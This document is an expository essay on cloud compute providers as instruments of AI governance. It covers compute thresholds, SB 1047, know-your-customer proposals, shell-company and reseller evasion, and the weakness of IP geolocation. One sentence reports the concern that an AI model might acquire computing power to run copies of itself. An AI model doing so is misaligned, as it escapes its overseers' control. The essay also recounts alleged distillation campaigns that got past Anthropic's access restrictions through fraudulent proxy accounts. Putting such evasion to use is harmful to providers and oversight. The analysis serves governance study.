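# Cloud Providers' Control over Data and Computing Work as a Means of Governing AI

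## Rented computing power and what a provider may hold over its customer

Cloud computing is the renting of computers over a network. A customer pays a provider to use processors, storage and connections in a data centre, and gives them up when the work ends. Providers include the large cloud companies (Amazon, Microsoft, Google), smaller firms that specialise in AI, and operators of single data centres. AI developers often train and run their models on rented machines because large installations are expensive to build.

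Governments already make private firms check and stop other people on the state's behalf. Airlines verify passengers' identities and refuse boarding, and banks keep records and block suspicious payments. In *Governing Through the Cloud*, Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) proposed a similar role for firms that rent out computing power, which would keep records, verify what their customers do, and cut off customers who break the rules. It is not obvious how much of this a provider can do. A provider that knows who its customer is and which network addresses the customer logs in from may have real control over that customer's data and computing work, or it may only be able to tell whose they are.

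### The machines and the ways to rent them

AI work runs mainly on accelerators, chips that perform huge numbers of simple calculations in parallel, of which the graphics processor (GPU) is the best known. Several accelerators share one server, fast network links join servers into a cluster, and the data centre supplies power, cooling and physical security. In early 2024, when Heim and colleagues wrote, developers used clusters of thousands to tens of thousands of accelerators for the most advanced models.

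A workload is any computing task that a customer runs. Training is the workload that produces a model by repeatedly adjusting its weights, the numbers that determine its output, using a large body of data. A big training run is one job that occupies many chips for weeks or months. Inference is the use of the finished model to answer requests. The difference matters to a regulator because, as *Beyond Training* (2026) points out, training customers tend to be large, identifiable companies that commit to long jobs, whereas inference consists of large numbers of small requests, many of them generated by other programs.

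The standard vocabulary for renting computing power comes from *The NIST Definition of Cloud Computing* (Mell and Grance, 2011), published by the US standards agency. Under infrastructure as a service (IaaS), the customer rents processors, storage and networks and installs any software on them, including the operating system. The definition gives the customer control over operating systems, storage and applications, and leaves the underlying infrastructure to the provider. In practice, both parties have some control over storage. The customer decides what to write on a disk and whether to encrypt it, but the disk is in the provider's building and the provider can still disconnect it.

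IaaS customers usually rent virtual machines. The provider's software divides a physical server into several virtual ones, each with its own operating system, and runs in a layer beneath them. A customer with heavy workloads may prefer to rent a whole physical server, known as "bare metal". The customer is then responsible for all the software on the machine, and the provider no longer has a layer beneath the operating system. Heim and colleagues point out that the provider still controls the network.

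Other customers use a managed model service instead of renting machines. They send questions to a model that the provider runs, so the questions and answers pass through the provider's own software. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) treats monitoring differently in the two cases. A provider of managed services could keep and inspect particular logs when an automatic filter flags likely misuse, whereas monitoring the content of customers who rent hardware and run their own models might have to wait for advances in confidential computing, a hardware protection that keeps data unreadable to the provider even while the chip processes it.

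Some customers are resellers, which rent capacity from a provider and rent it out to others. The provider then has a contract with the reseller but may have no dealings with the people whose models run on its machines.

Under all these arrangements the provider runs a management layer, a set of systems for creating, billing, connecting and shutting down machines. It assigns hardware to each customer's order and counts the hours used, while related software tracks power draw, temperature and the state of the network. The customer's operating system, code and data are inside the rented machine, separate from this layer, so the provider can delete a virtual machine without reading any of its files.

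### Training-compute thresholds

Lawmakers who want to regulate only the most powerful models need some way to pick them out, and several have counted arithmetic. A training-compute threshold is a number of operations, each typically one multiplication or addition, above which a model's developer takes on extra legal duties. The estimate for a given training run is a product:

operations = number of chips × operations per second per chip × share of that speed achieved × seconds

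A cluster of 20,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 operations per second, performs 8 × 10^18 operations per second if the training software achieves 40% of the chips' maximum speed. At that rate, it reaches 10^26 operations after about 145 days.

President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, set its reporting threshold at 10^26 training operations. The European Union's AI Act attaches additional requirements at 10^25. In *To Govern AI, We Must Govern Compute*, Heim, Anderljung and Belfield (2024) supported such thresholds because computing power is easy to measure and a model's performance on its training task improves predictably with the computing power used to train it. They also noted that AlphaFold 2, a specialised system that predicts how proteins fold, outperformed humans at its task after fewer than 10^23 training operations. A threshold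 may therefore miss dangerous models that are small.

A duty that starts at 10^26 operations appeals to providers because it leaves alone nearly all their customers, who rent too few machines to come near that threshold.

### Identification, observation, control and authority

The claim that a provider "controls" its customers can mean four different things.

Identification means establishing who holds an account and, if it is a company, who owns or directs it. Observation means learning what kind of work a customer runs and how much, which need not involve reading the customer's code or data. Control is the practical ability to allow, limit, redirect or stop a customer's computing work or data. Authority is the right or duty, under a contract or law, to use that ability.

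A large cloud company often has some of each, which makes it easy to run them together. Four imagined providers pull them apart.

Suppose a provider rents out bare-metal servers at a flat yearly price. It has copies of the passports of the customer's directors, an extract from the company register and a verified bank account. It doesn't monitor the machines, and the customer has encrypted the disks. The provider could tell a regulator within the hour who the customer is, but not whether the servers were forecasting the weather or training a language model.

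Suppose a cloud provider sells computing capacity through a reseller. The provider's monitoring shows eight thousand accelerators under steady load for six weeks, exchanging data throughout, which looks very much like a large training run. But the account is in the reseller's name, so the provider does not know who ordered the work.

Some data centre operators lease floor space and electricity to a cloud company, which brings its own servers and finds its own customers. Such an operator has almost complete control over whether the machines run, because it can cut the power to the whole hall. But it cannot tell whose work the machines are doing or what that work is, so cutting the power is a poor way to enforce a rule against one customer.

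Finally, imagine a provider that runs computing services for a government ministry. It has vetted the ministry, it can see what each workload is, and one of its engineers could suspend the account with a single command. The contract forbids suspension without a court order. If the provider came to believe that the ministry was breaking a rule on AI, it could suspend the account, but doing so without a court order would breach the contract.

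A provider can also have the authority to stop a customer's model but not the ability. For example, a court might order it to stop a model that the customer has already moved to another firm's machines.

Heim and colleagues divide the subject differently, into security, record keeping, verification and enforcement. Their "verification" includes checking both who the customer is and what the customer runs, which can succeed or fail separately, as the bare-metal firm and the reseller's supplier show. But they too insist on separating verification from enforcement. A provider might cut off a customer based on police intelligence without verifying anything itself, or it might find a violation and report it but leave the machines running.

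### A real text: SB 1047's clause on computing clusters

In August 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, a bill by Senator Scott Wiener. Most of it concerned developers of "covered models", which until 2027 were mainly models whose training took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million at market prices for cloud computing. Section 22604 dealt with anyone who operated a "computing cluster", defined as machines that were connected by a data centre network faster than 100 gigabits per second, could be used for AI training, and had a theoretical maximum of at least 10^20 operations per second. Running at that maximum, the smallest such cluster would take about eleven and a half days to perform 10^26 operations.

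The duties began when a customer used enough computing power to train a covered model. They resembled both the know-your-customer (KYC) checks banks use to verify their clients and a rule on foreign cloud customers that the US Commerce Department had proposed earlier that year.

| What the operator had to do | What this gives the operator |
|---|---|
| Obtain the customer's identity, means and source of payment, email address, telephone number and business purpose | Identification, plus the customer's account of its plans |
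| Assess whether the customer intends to train a covered model; for repeat customers, validate the details and assess again before each use | A judgement about the work before it starts |
| Keep the Internet Protocol (IP) addresses from which the customer reaches or administers the machines, with dates and times | A record of connections |
| Keep records of these steps for seven years and hand them to the Attorney General on request | Evidence for an investigation |
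| Implement the capability to promptly shut down any resources that train or operate models under the customer's control | Control |

Only the duty in the last row gives the provider control. The first duty, to identify the customer, is fairly light. The California Legislature's *SB 1047* (2024) did not mention the customer's owners, and it let an operator accept corporate contact details in place of an individual's. The bill's April draft had listed IP addresses, the numerical labels that route traffic across the internet, as part of a customer's "basic identifying information". The final text moved them into a separate duty to keep logs, which seems the better place for them, since a log of addresses is mainly a record of connections.

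The assessment of intended use came closest to observation, but it concerned only what the customer planned to do, and an operator might have met it by asking the customer and judging the answer. The clause did not require anyone to look at what the machines were doing once they were running, apart from whatever metering the operator needed to notice that a customer had passed the threshold.

The clause also did not require operators to refuse, limit or stop any customer, and left that decision to them. *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (California Senate Judiciary Committee, 2024) quoted Wiener's explanation that the KYC policies would help prevent misuse of AI by "malicious actors and geopolitical adversaries". Knowing a customer's name prevents misuse only if someone then acts against that customer, or if the fear of such action keeps the customer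 away.

Authority is the weakest part. The version that the Senate committee analysed in April required a capability for full shutdown "in the event of an emergency". In June, *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, 2024) left those words out of its summary and described the duty as covering any resources being used to train a covered model. The final text also covered resources that operate models, and the only condition for using the shutdown had disappeared.

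The bill required developers to describe in detail the conditions under which they would shut down their own models, and to consider whether a shutdown might disrupt critical infrastructure. It set no such conditions for cluster operators, and the clause covering them named no official who could order a shutdown. An operator could have complied by building the ability to shut customers down and never using it. The authority to use it would have had to come from elsewhere, such as the operator's contract with its customer, or a court, since the bill allowed the Attorney General to sue over violations and seek an injunction. Fines for operators were capped at $50,000 for a first violation, $100,000 for a later one and $10 million in total for related violations. The customers in question would have been renting enough computing power for a training run worth more than $100 million.

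Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024, so no operator had to comply. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) acknowledged that the bill covered firms "providing the computing power", but he objected to selecting models by their cost and size because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He did not discuss the shutdown switch or who should be able to order its use.

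## Knowing who the customer is

SB 1047 listed the details an operator would have had to collect about a customer, but gave little guidance on how to verify them. Banks have faced that problem for decades, and most plans for cloud providers copy the banks' procedure.

### The steps of a check

A hypothetical company, Harbour Analytics, wants to rent 4,000 accelerators for three months. The provider first collects the company's name, its registered address, its directors' names and details of the bank account it will pay from.

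So far, all these details have come from Harbour itself. The provider verifies them against evidence from another source, such as the national company register or a director's passport. It aims to form a reasonable belief about who the customer is, because it can rarely be certain.

The provider needs to identify the beneficial owner, the person who ultimately owns or controls the customer. If the register shows that Harbour Holdings owns all of Harbour Analytics, the provider has to find out who owns Harbour Holdings, and continue until it reaches human beings. The usual US test counts anyone who owns at least 25% of the company or exercises "substantial control" over it. The 25% threshold is easy to check but also easy to avoid, for example by dividing the shares equally among five cousins. A cousin who directs the company would still have substantial control, but a share register doesn't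 show who that is.

The provider then screens all these names against government lists. In the United States the main ones are the Treasury's list of sanctioned people and organisations and the Commerce Department's Entity List, which names foreign organisations that exporters need a licence to send certain goods to. The provider needs to check any match further, because many people share a name.

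This information describes Harbour only on the day of the check. Its owners might sell it a month later, or it might order ten times as many chips, so the provider has to recheck from time to time and whenever something important changes. The provider also keeps the evidence, with notes on any discrepancies and how it settled them, so that investigators can use the file after Harbour closes its account.

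### Egan and Heim's scheme for large customers

A provider could check the identity of every customer or only of those that matter most to AI policy. In *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, Egan and Heim (2023) proposed that the US government require checks only on customers whose total computing passes a threshold. They suggested starting at roughly the amount used to train the leading models of the day, such as OpenAI's GPT-4. By one estimate GPT-4 cost $50 million to train, so the rule would have covered only a handful of models.

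Providers can count a customer's operations from the chip-hours they bill. Egan and Heim suggested warnings at 50% and 80% of the threshold, to leave time for the check. If a customer reached the threshold unchecked, the provider would cut off access. Egan and Heim expected few borderline cases, because most customers use far less computing power than a frontier developer does.

Egan and Heim proposed the checks mainly because of a gap in US export controls, which at the time restricted sales of advanced chips to China but did not stop Chinese firms from renting the same chips over a network. They opposed a blanket ban on such rentals, which they thought would take business from American providers and push China towards its own suppliers. They also saw an advantage in renting, because a provider can end a rental at any time, whereas the US government can't recall an exported chip or control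 how it is used. The government would also learn from the checks who was working on the most powerful models, and later safety rules could use the same checks.

Egan and Heim wanted detailed records on this small group of customers. These would include the members of the customer's board and, for each beneficial owner, any aliases, date and place of birth, home address and government identity number. The government would define "high-risk" profiles, and providers would report customers who fitted them. Possible warning signs included money from an unclear source and a request for much more computing power than the best existing models had needed. In a footnote, they gave another reason to check that a customer is a legitimate legal entity: an AI model might try to acquire computing power for itself, for instance to run copies of itself.

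There are also some warnings in the history of banking regulation. US regulators did not enforce the Bank Secrecy Act's reporting rules between 1972 and 1985, and few banks complied. A $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston in 1985 led to a sharp rise in reports. But banks had to report transactions above $10,000 in a day, so customers adapted by splitting their money into smaller amounts, a practice known as structuring.

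An AI developer could do something similar by spreading its work over several providers and staying below the threshold at each. This would be inconvenient, since developers prefer one large cluster with fast links between the chips. Egan and Heim still wanted providers to share information about their customers, perhaps with private set intersection, a cryptographic method that lets two firms find the customers they have in common without revealing the others. Competition law might restrict this, so they asked the government for guidance on what rivals may share.

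### The Commerce Department's 2024 proposal

By then the US government had been working on a much broader rule for over two years. The White House's *Executive Order 13984* (2021), which President Trump signed the day before he left office, was a response to foreign hackers who rent American servers. According to SC Media's *Last-minute Trump order adds new security regulation to cloud providers*, the Commerce Department had 180 days to produce rules on verifying foreign customers' identities. The department took three years to publish even a proposal. Allison and Triolo's *Know-Your-Customer Is Coming for the Cloud* (2024) attributes the delay to industry opposition and the project's revival to President Biden's AI order of October 2023, which added duties on resellers and AI training.

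The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024) set out the combined rule in January 2024. It covered every US provider of rented infrastructure, including US resellers and free trials, whether or not the customers had anything to do with AI. Each provider would collect at least the following from everyone who applied for an account:

- name and address
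- means and source of payment
- email addresses and telephone numbers
- the IP addresses used to reach or administer the account, whose worth as evidence is a separate matter.

Companies would also have to identify their beneficial owners, meaning anyone who owns at least 25% of the company or has substantial control over it. The department left out national identity numbers, which it considered burdensome and unnecessary.

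Providers would have verified only foreign customers and foreign beneficial owners. They would have collected an American customer's details without checking them, unless a foreign owner joined the account or the customer resold part of it to a foreigner. Each provider would have needed procedures for when to refuse an account, monitor it more closely or close it if the provider couldn't verify someone. It would have kept the records for two years after the customer last used or closed the account, compared with seven years in SB 1047.

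Foreign resellers would also need their own identity checks. The US provider would have to obtain a reseller's written procedures and give them to the department within ten days of a request. If the provider received evidence that the reseller had no such procedures or ignored them, it would have 30 days to end the relationship.

Providers would also have to report when they knew that a foreign customer was renting machines to train a large model with capabilities useful for cyberattacks. "Knowledge" would include awareness of a high probability, so a provider could not avoid the duty by choosing not to look. The department had not yet set a number of operations or any other technical test for deciding which models counted.

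According to Allison and Triolo, the reports would have included how much computing power the run would use, when it would start and finish, information about the model, and the customer's cybersecurity practices. A provider could work out some of this from its own records but would have to ask the customer for the rest. The i2Coalition, a trade association, wanted the rule to let providers rely on customers' own certifications about their models (*Comments of Internet Infrastructure Coalition*, 2024). That would have been easy for providers, but a customer willing to lie about its name would presumably lie about its model too.

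The "special measures" went beyond identification by letting the Secretary of Commerce order providers to refuse or restrict the accounts of certain foreign persons. These were people who had repeatedly used American cloud services for malicious cyber activity, or supplied the services to others who did. If a significant number of them operated from one country, the order could cover anyone located there. The Secretary would first investigate, consult other departments and publish the reasons. Unlike SB 1047, the proposal named an official who could order providers to act, but that power depended on evidence of hacking. A foreign laboratory that trained a dangerous model but had never attacked anyone would not have met the test for a measure against a named person.

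### Its status in late 2026, and the House bill

The proposal seems never to have become a rule. The AGORA database entry *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, based on a March 2025 copy of the text, still listed it as proposed. By then President Trump had revoked Biden's AI order, which was the basis for the training reports and the duties for foreign resellers. Trump's own 2021 order was a separate document.

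In January 2026 Congressman Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, had a bill drafted that would have given the Commerce Department 180 days to issue regulations requiring providers to verify their foreign customers (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). The 2021 order had asked for roughly the same thing, which suggests that the department had not finished the work. The bill would also have required providers to alert the intelligence agencies when a customer had links to certain foreign entities.

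The bill that Gottheimer introduced in June with John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House's China committee, is much weaker than the January draft, which would have required providers to identify their customers. The June bill would allow providers to report suspected misuse to the Commerce Department if they wish (Office of Congressman Josh Gottheimer, *Gottheimer, Moolenaar Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Close Loophole*, 2026). Existing law generally forbids them to give the government a customer's content or records, so a provider that volunteers a suspicious customer's name may be breaking the law.

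The two versions are easy to confuse. Ripon Advance's *Moolenaar's bipartisan bill would protect U.S. export controls for AI chips* described the bill as a set of KYC requirements, and Moolenaar said in the June press release that it would require providers to verify their users. But the official title in the House record, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Cloud Security Act* (2026), refers only to exceptions for notifying the government. The House sent the bill to its Judiciary Committee, and the bill will lapse unless Congress passes it before the term ends in January 2027.

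### Four ways to rent under another name

A foreign laboratory that was on the Entity List and expected to fail any check under its own name could most easily have got round the 2024 proposal by claiming to be American. *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS*, from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, points out that a provider can't separate foreign customers from domestic ones unless the domestic ones also prove who they are. The Commerce Department itself asked for comments on whether the details it had chosen would be enough to tell them apart.

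A more careful laboratory would form a shell company, which has no staff or business of its own, and pay someone to pose as its owner. In *Global Shell Games* (2012), Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and Jason Sharman tested how easy it is to obtain an anonymous company. Posing as consultants, they sent more than 7,400 emails to over 3,700 firms in 182 countries that set up companies for clients. International standards require such firms to identify their clients. In 48% of replies, the firm did not ask for proper identification, and in 22% it did not ask for any identity documents.

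The researchers also varied the emails at random. Some mentioned the international rules or the penalties for breaking them, but this did not make the firms more careful. When the supposed client offered to pay extra for confidentiality, fewer firms asked for certified documents. Firms in tax havens followed the rules more often than firms in rich countries such as the United States and Britain.

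Since then, the United States has tried to make companies disclose their owners and largely given up. Egan and Heim hoped that a federal reporting requirement, due to start in January 2024, would make it harder to hide ownership behind shell companies. In March 2025 the Treasury exempted all companies formed in the United States from the requirement. A provider therefore can't count on the federal government having collected the names of a Delaware company's owners.

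The laboratory could also use a subsidiary, and then it might not have to lie. Suppose a publicly traded Chinese company sets up a subsidiary in California and hires a local manager. The Commerce proposal defined beneficial owners as individuals. If thousands of investors hold the parent's shares, perhaps no individual owns 25% of it, and the beneficial owner is then whoever has "substantial control", a phrase the department was still asking the public to help define. A provider might reasonably enter only the local manager's name. For that customer, it would be better to ask where the ultimate parent has its headquarters. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains that an export rule of November 2026 uses this test.

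If an AI laboratory rented computing through a reseller, the cloud provider might never learn who the laboratory was. Under the 2024 proposal, the reseller would have kept the laboratory's name in its files, while the US provider would have had a copy of the reseller's procedures and, if the work was a large training run, a report. Investigators would have depended on the foreign reseller to have checked the customer's identity properly and to be willing to share the result. The Commerce Department couldn't estimate how many foreign resellers there were, because only the providers knew.

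The hardest case for a KYC check is a real customer that lends out its account. A university department might pass every test and then let an outside laboratory log in with its password. ITIF notes that criminals also sell access to verified accounts. Checking the customer's documents more carefully won't help, because they are all genuine. The provider might notice that the account had suddenly begun to use far more chips, but only if it was monitoring usage.

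### Banks see the payment

ITIF's most serious objection is to the comparison with banking. A bank can see a transaction's amount and the accounts at either end, so when it reports a suspicious payment, it reports what investigators want to know about. Cloud providers generally don't see the content of their customers' work. Their reports might show that a verified company rented many machines in March, but a report on an innocent customer would show the same thing.

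Cloud providers also lack the staff and legal protection that banks have. Many would have to check identity documents by hand, remotely and in dozens of languages. The Bank Secrecy Act protects banks from liability for what they report, and ITIF complains that cloud providers have no equivalent. ITIF also raises objections about privacy and lost trade.

Success hasn't come easily in banking either. Egan and Heim cite an estimate that US financial institutions spent $40.7 billion on complying with financial crime rules in 2022. Mayer Brown's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Directing Federal Financial Regulators to Address Risks* (2026) reports that in May 2026, more than fifty years after the Bank Secrecy Act, the President ordered regulators to propose stronger customer identification at banks.

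The best reply is that there are few large AI customers. The Commerce Department's cost estimate allowed about 20 minutes of a manager's time, or $39, to check each new account. That might be enough to catch a careless fraudster. But a provider about to rent out $50 million of computing time can afford to spend much more on verifying who the customer is, such as by visiting its office and calling its investors.

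Egan and Heim note that orders of this size usually go through a sales team, which already wants to know whether the customer can pay. They also suggest that government investigators could make their own spot checks. Under these conditions, a shell company with no history might well get a small account, but it would have trouble explaining why it needed thousands of accelerators.

This reply seems right to me for the largest training runs, and it answers much of ITIF's objection about forged papers and overworked staff. It is a weaker answer when the papers are genuine. The group of customers to check may also grow. Egan and Heim expected the computing power used in training to double every six to twelve months, which would bring more customers above any fixed threshold. The government could raise the threshold to keep the number manageable, but it would then stop checking customers who can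 train models as powerful as the ones that originally worried it.

The reply also does not refute the point about content. To find out what a customer is running, Egan and Heim suggest looking at chip-hours and how the chips are connected, which means observing the work.

### What a verified name makes possible

A provider that verifies its customers' names can refuse those whom the government has restricted. This requires a list that names the right customers. It also requires other providers to make the same check, since otherwise a refused customer can buy from them.

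Investigators can use the customer's name after something has gone wrong. The Commerce Department complained that foreign hackers give up their rented machines and move to new ones before officials can get information through the courts. If the provider keeps a customer's record after the account is closed, investigators have somewhere to begin. At best, the record shows who was responsible for the account, and that may not be the person who used it.

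A court can also hold an identified customer liable, provided that the customer or its assets are within the court's reach. Under the 2024 proposal, providers would have faced civil or criminal penalties for failing to set up an identification programme or to report a training run they should have known about. A provider with a thorough file on a customer would also find it harder to claim that it did not know whom it was dealing with.

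But many AI rules are aimed at well-known developers, such as OpenAI. If such a company trained a model above a legal threshold without telling the regulator, or skipped a legally required safety test, KYC checks would not detect the violation.

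## What a network address reveals

The Bureau of Industry and Security wanted each foreign customer's file to include network addresses for "ongoing verification" of who owned or controlled the account. How useful an address is for this depends on who assigns it and how traffic is handled in transit.

### Addresses and routes

IP addresses come in two versions. IPv4, which is older and still dominant, allows about 4.3 billion addresses, too few for everyone to have their own. The newer version, IPv6, allows more than anyone could use.

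A global body gives large blocks of network addresses to five regional registries, which allocate smaller blocks to internet companies, cloud providers and universities. These organisations then assign single addresses to their own users, sometimes for only a few hours. Anyone can look up which organisation holds a block, usually an internet company, but only that company's records can link an address to a subscriber. Since the subscriber may change from one day to the next, investigators need the exact time of the connection as well as the address.

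Data travels in small packets, each carrying its source and destination addresses. Every large network announces to its neighbours which blocks of addresses it can deliver to, and the neighbours pass the announcements on. A router checks a packet's destination against these announcements to decide which router to send it to next. No single network chooses the whole path, and the reply may take a different path back.

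Heim and colleagues include IP addresses in the customer information that providers already collect, and warn that customers can falsify much of it. A customer can't fake a login address just by putting a false source address on a packet, because the provider's replies would go to the wrong place and the login would fail. The logged address therefore normally belongs to a machine that took part in the exchange, though that machine may only have been relaying someone else's traffic.

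### Login addresses and machine addresses

Two kinds of address matter when a customer rents a machine, and policy texts tend to confuse them. One is the login address, from which the customer connects. The customer's office network or phone company assigns it. The cloud provider records this address and can refuse connections from it, but can't take it away from whoever is using it.

The provider normally assigns a rented machine's address from one of its own blocks, filters the machine's traffic with a firewall, and can withdraw the address. Some large customers bring their own block of addresses and have the provider announce it for them. The provider can stop announcing the block, but the customer can then take it to another provider.

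The effect of withdrawing a machine's address depends on the workload. A model that answers requests from the public would go offline at once. Heim and colleagues expect large training runs to exchange little data with outside networks, so such a run might continue after the customer lost contact with the machines. To stop it, the provider would have to use its management layer.

The Commerce proposal's duty covered only login addresses, which have some uses. If thirty accounts in different names all log in from one small office, the provider has good reason to look for a common owner. After an attack, a timestamped address may lead investigators to an internet service provider and then to a subscriber.

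But the subscriber may not have been the person at the keyboard. An address also doesn't show the user's nationality. For example, a Chinese engineer who works in Berlin for an American company has a German address. The address doesn't show who owns the employer, or whether the engineer logged in to train a language model or fix a payroll system.

### How well databases locate an address

A provider can estimate a customer's location by looking up their network address in a geolocation database, which assigns one location to each range of addresses. According to *A Study of Geolocation Databases* (2010), vendors at the time claimed at least 97% accuracy for countries and 80% for cities, but outsiders could not easily check these figures. A team that checked some databases in 2011 concluded that they could claim accuracy for countries "but certainly not city-level", as quoted in *Differences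 in Online Course Usage and IP Geolocation Bias* (2019).

In early 2026, Nabi, Bliton and colleagues ran a much larger test, reported in *Lost in the Prefix* (2026). They compared four widely used databases with 37,302 observations in 175 countries, all of addresses whose true location they already knew. The addresses came from a worldwide network of measuring devices whose operators report the coordinates, and from internet speed tests at schools with known positions.

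| Measure | Range across the four databases |
|---|---|
| Observations placed in the wrong country | Under 1% in each |
| Median error, fixed connections | 3–16 km |
| Median error, mobile connections | 179–207 km |
| Errors above 100 km, Europe | 9–20% |
| Errors above 100 km, the Americas | 8–22% |
| Errors above 100 km, Asia | 53–61% |
| Errors above 100 km, Africa | 66–72% |

A network address usually identifies the right country for a customer who isn't hiding their location. It is a fair guide to the city on a fixed line in Europe, but a poor one on a phone. Even on fixed lines, the worst tenth of errors ran to hundreds of kilometres. One database publishes a radius that should contain the true location, but 51% of the observations fell outside it.

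The main cause of location errors is that a single address range can cover users who are far apart. Between 32% and 40% of the ranges that Nabi and colleagues could check covered users more than 100 km apart, so no single location could have been right for all of them. The high figures for Asia and Africa may overstate the problem for cloud customers, because many of the observations there came from schools, and a company's office in Singapore is probably easier to locate than a rural school on a mobile network.

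The figure of under 1% also comes from a favourable sample. Nabi and colleagues removed addresses that appeared at more than one device or school because these probably belonged to shared connections or virtual private networks (VPNs). That was sensible for measuring the databases, but a provider trying to catch a dishonest customer is interested in exactly those addresses.

### Shared and borrowed addresses

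Because IPv4 addresses are scarce, many internet companies put large numbers of subscribers behind each one. Giotsas and Fayed write in *One IP address, many users* that a single address may now represent hundreds or even thousands of people. Two accounts that log in from such an address may have nothing else in common, and a provider that blocks it may lock out customers who have done nothing wrong.

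A VPN sends a customer's traffic through an intermediate server, so the cloud provider records that server's address instead of the customer's. Many companies require their staff to use a VPN for security, so using one is not evidence of bad intent.

In *Should You Trust Your VPN Location?*, Dowling, Martins and Donnini tested whether VPN servers are where the companies claim. They connected to 20 popular services, collected about 150,000 addresses where the traffic exited, and measured how quickly each replied to machines in known places. Signals in optical fibre travel roughly 200 km per millisecond, so the reply time sets a maximum distance. One server supposedly in the Bahamas replied to a machine in Miami in 0.27 milliseconds, round trip, so it can't have been more than about 27 km away. The nearest Bahamian island is about 80 km from Miami.

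Of the 20 VPN services, 17 sent some traffic out through a different country from the one they advertised. The team also found roughly 8,000 cases in which commonly used databases placed a server in the wrong country, often because they relied on the location the address's owner had declared. Dowling and his co-authors work for IPinfo, which sells location data based on this kind of measurement, so they have an interest in showing that its competitors are inaccurate. On mobile connections, Nabi and colleagues found that IPinfo's own median error was 179 km, hardly better than its rivals'. Even when a database locates a VPN server correctly, the customer may be on another continent.

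Residential proxies are harder to spot than VPNs because they pass traffic through ordinary home connections. A VPN's addresses usually belong to a data centre, which may make them look suspicious. Claremont Graduate University (2025) gives the example of an address that appears to belong to a household in Seattle but carries traffic from anywhere in the world.

### The accounts that copied Claude

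Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, had to work out who was behind such addresses. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), it accused three Chinese laboratories, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. They allegedly used the answers to train their own models, a technique called distillation. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, so the laboratories went through proxy services that resell it. One service ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and replaced those that Anthropic banned.

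Anthropic lists matching IP addresses among its evidence, but gives more weight to other records when describing the individual campaigns. The DeepSeek accounts shared payment methods and sent requests in coordinated patterns, and Anthropic traced them to particular researchers through request metadata. For Moonshot, the metadata matched the public profiles of senior staff. Anthropic linked a campaign to MiniMax partly through "infrastructure indicators", which may include addresses, and then compared the timing with the company's public product plans. In some cases, other firms had seen the same actors on their own platforms.

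The addresses probably helped Anthropic group the accounts, but it needed other evidence to identify who was behind them. Unlike most cloud providers, Anthropic could also study the requests themselves, because it was running a managed model service. The requests were unusually repetitive and concentrated on a few skills. A firm that rents out bare-metal servers would have had the addresses and payment records but not the requests.

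Anthropic reports catching only one of the three campaigns, MiniMax's, while it was still under way. That campaign accounted for over 13 million of the exchanges, and when Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. Banning the accounts Anthropic found could not recover the answers it had already sent.

This account comes entirely from Anthropic, which has a commercial interest in the matter. The three laboratories did not respond to CNBC's questions about the accusations, according to *Mii de conturi false, folosite pentru accesarea modelelor Anthropic*, a report in the Romanian newspaper Adevărul based on a CNBC story.

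In *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026), Anthropic described further campaigns, including one in which Moonshot allegedly used 5,380 fraudulent accounts, most of which "appeared to be located in Singapore and Japan". Over ten days, Moonshot reportedly sent Anthropic almost 300,000 requests from its own customers, who thought they were using its Kimi model. A question typed to Kimi in Chengdu could therefore have reached Anthropic from an account that appeared to be in Singapore, with a network address two steps removed from the person asking.

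Links between accounts can also mislead. Anthropic found that some accounts it had connected to another Chinese company, Alibaba, also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, because several companies bought access through the same proxy networks. When Anthropic banned one pool of nearly 5,000 Alibaba accounts, the traffic soon moved to a second pool.

Anthropic now tries to trace proxy traffic to an organisation before acting, rather than banning accounts one at a time. If an account seems to be reselling access or operating from a country Anthropic doesn't serve, the company may require the user to prove their identity and ban the account if they don't. Prompting such checks looks like the best use for a login address, since it is weak proof of identity but can be a good reason to ask for proof.

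### A Singapore address and machines in Malaysia

Suppose a provider in the Malaysian state of Johor rents 2,000 accelerators to a company registered in Singapore. The provider's log shows that at 9:14 on a Monday morning, someone logged in to the machines as an administrator from a Singapore network address.

The entry could come from an engineer in the company's Singapore office, which is the obvious explanation, but also from an engineer in Shanghai whose employer routes all staff through a Singapore VPN, or from a stranger with a stolen password and a residential proxy. Even the Singapore location is a little uncertain, since only a narrow strait separates Singapore from Johor and an error of 16 km could place the address on the wrong side.

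| Subject | What follows from the log entry | What the provider can do |
|---|---|---|
| The person who logged in | Someone had working credentials and used a connection that appears to be in Singapore | Refuse the address, cancel the credentials or ask for proof of identity |
| The company behind the account | Nothing about its owners | Check its documents or suspend the account |
| The route of the commands | They entered the provider's network from that address at 9:14; their earlier path is unknown | Filter them on arrival |
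| The training data and the finished model | Nothing, since they may travel over other connections | Record and filter traffic to and from the machines |
| The machines | Someone was administering them; the provider knows their location from its own inventory | Withdraw their addresses, disconnect them or shut them down |

The row about the company matters most for export rules that depend on where the ultimate parent company is headquartered, such as the US chip licence requirements that Holland & Knight (2026) describes. The engineer's network address will still be in Singapore even if the parent is in Beijing.

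The login log would not show where the training data came from. An administrator's commands might amount to a few kilobytes, while the training data could fill thousands of disks. The customer might have loaded that data from a storage service in Frankfurt a month earlier. To see the transfer, the provider would need separate records of the machines' own traffic.

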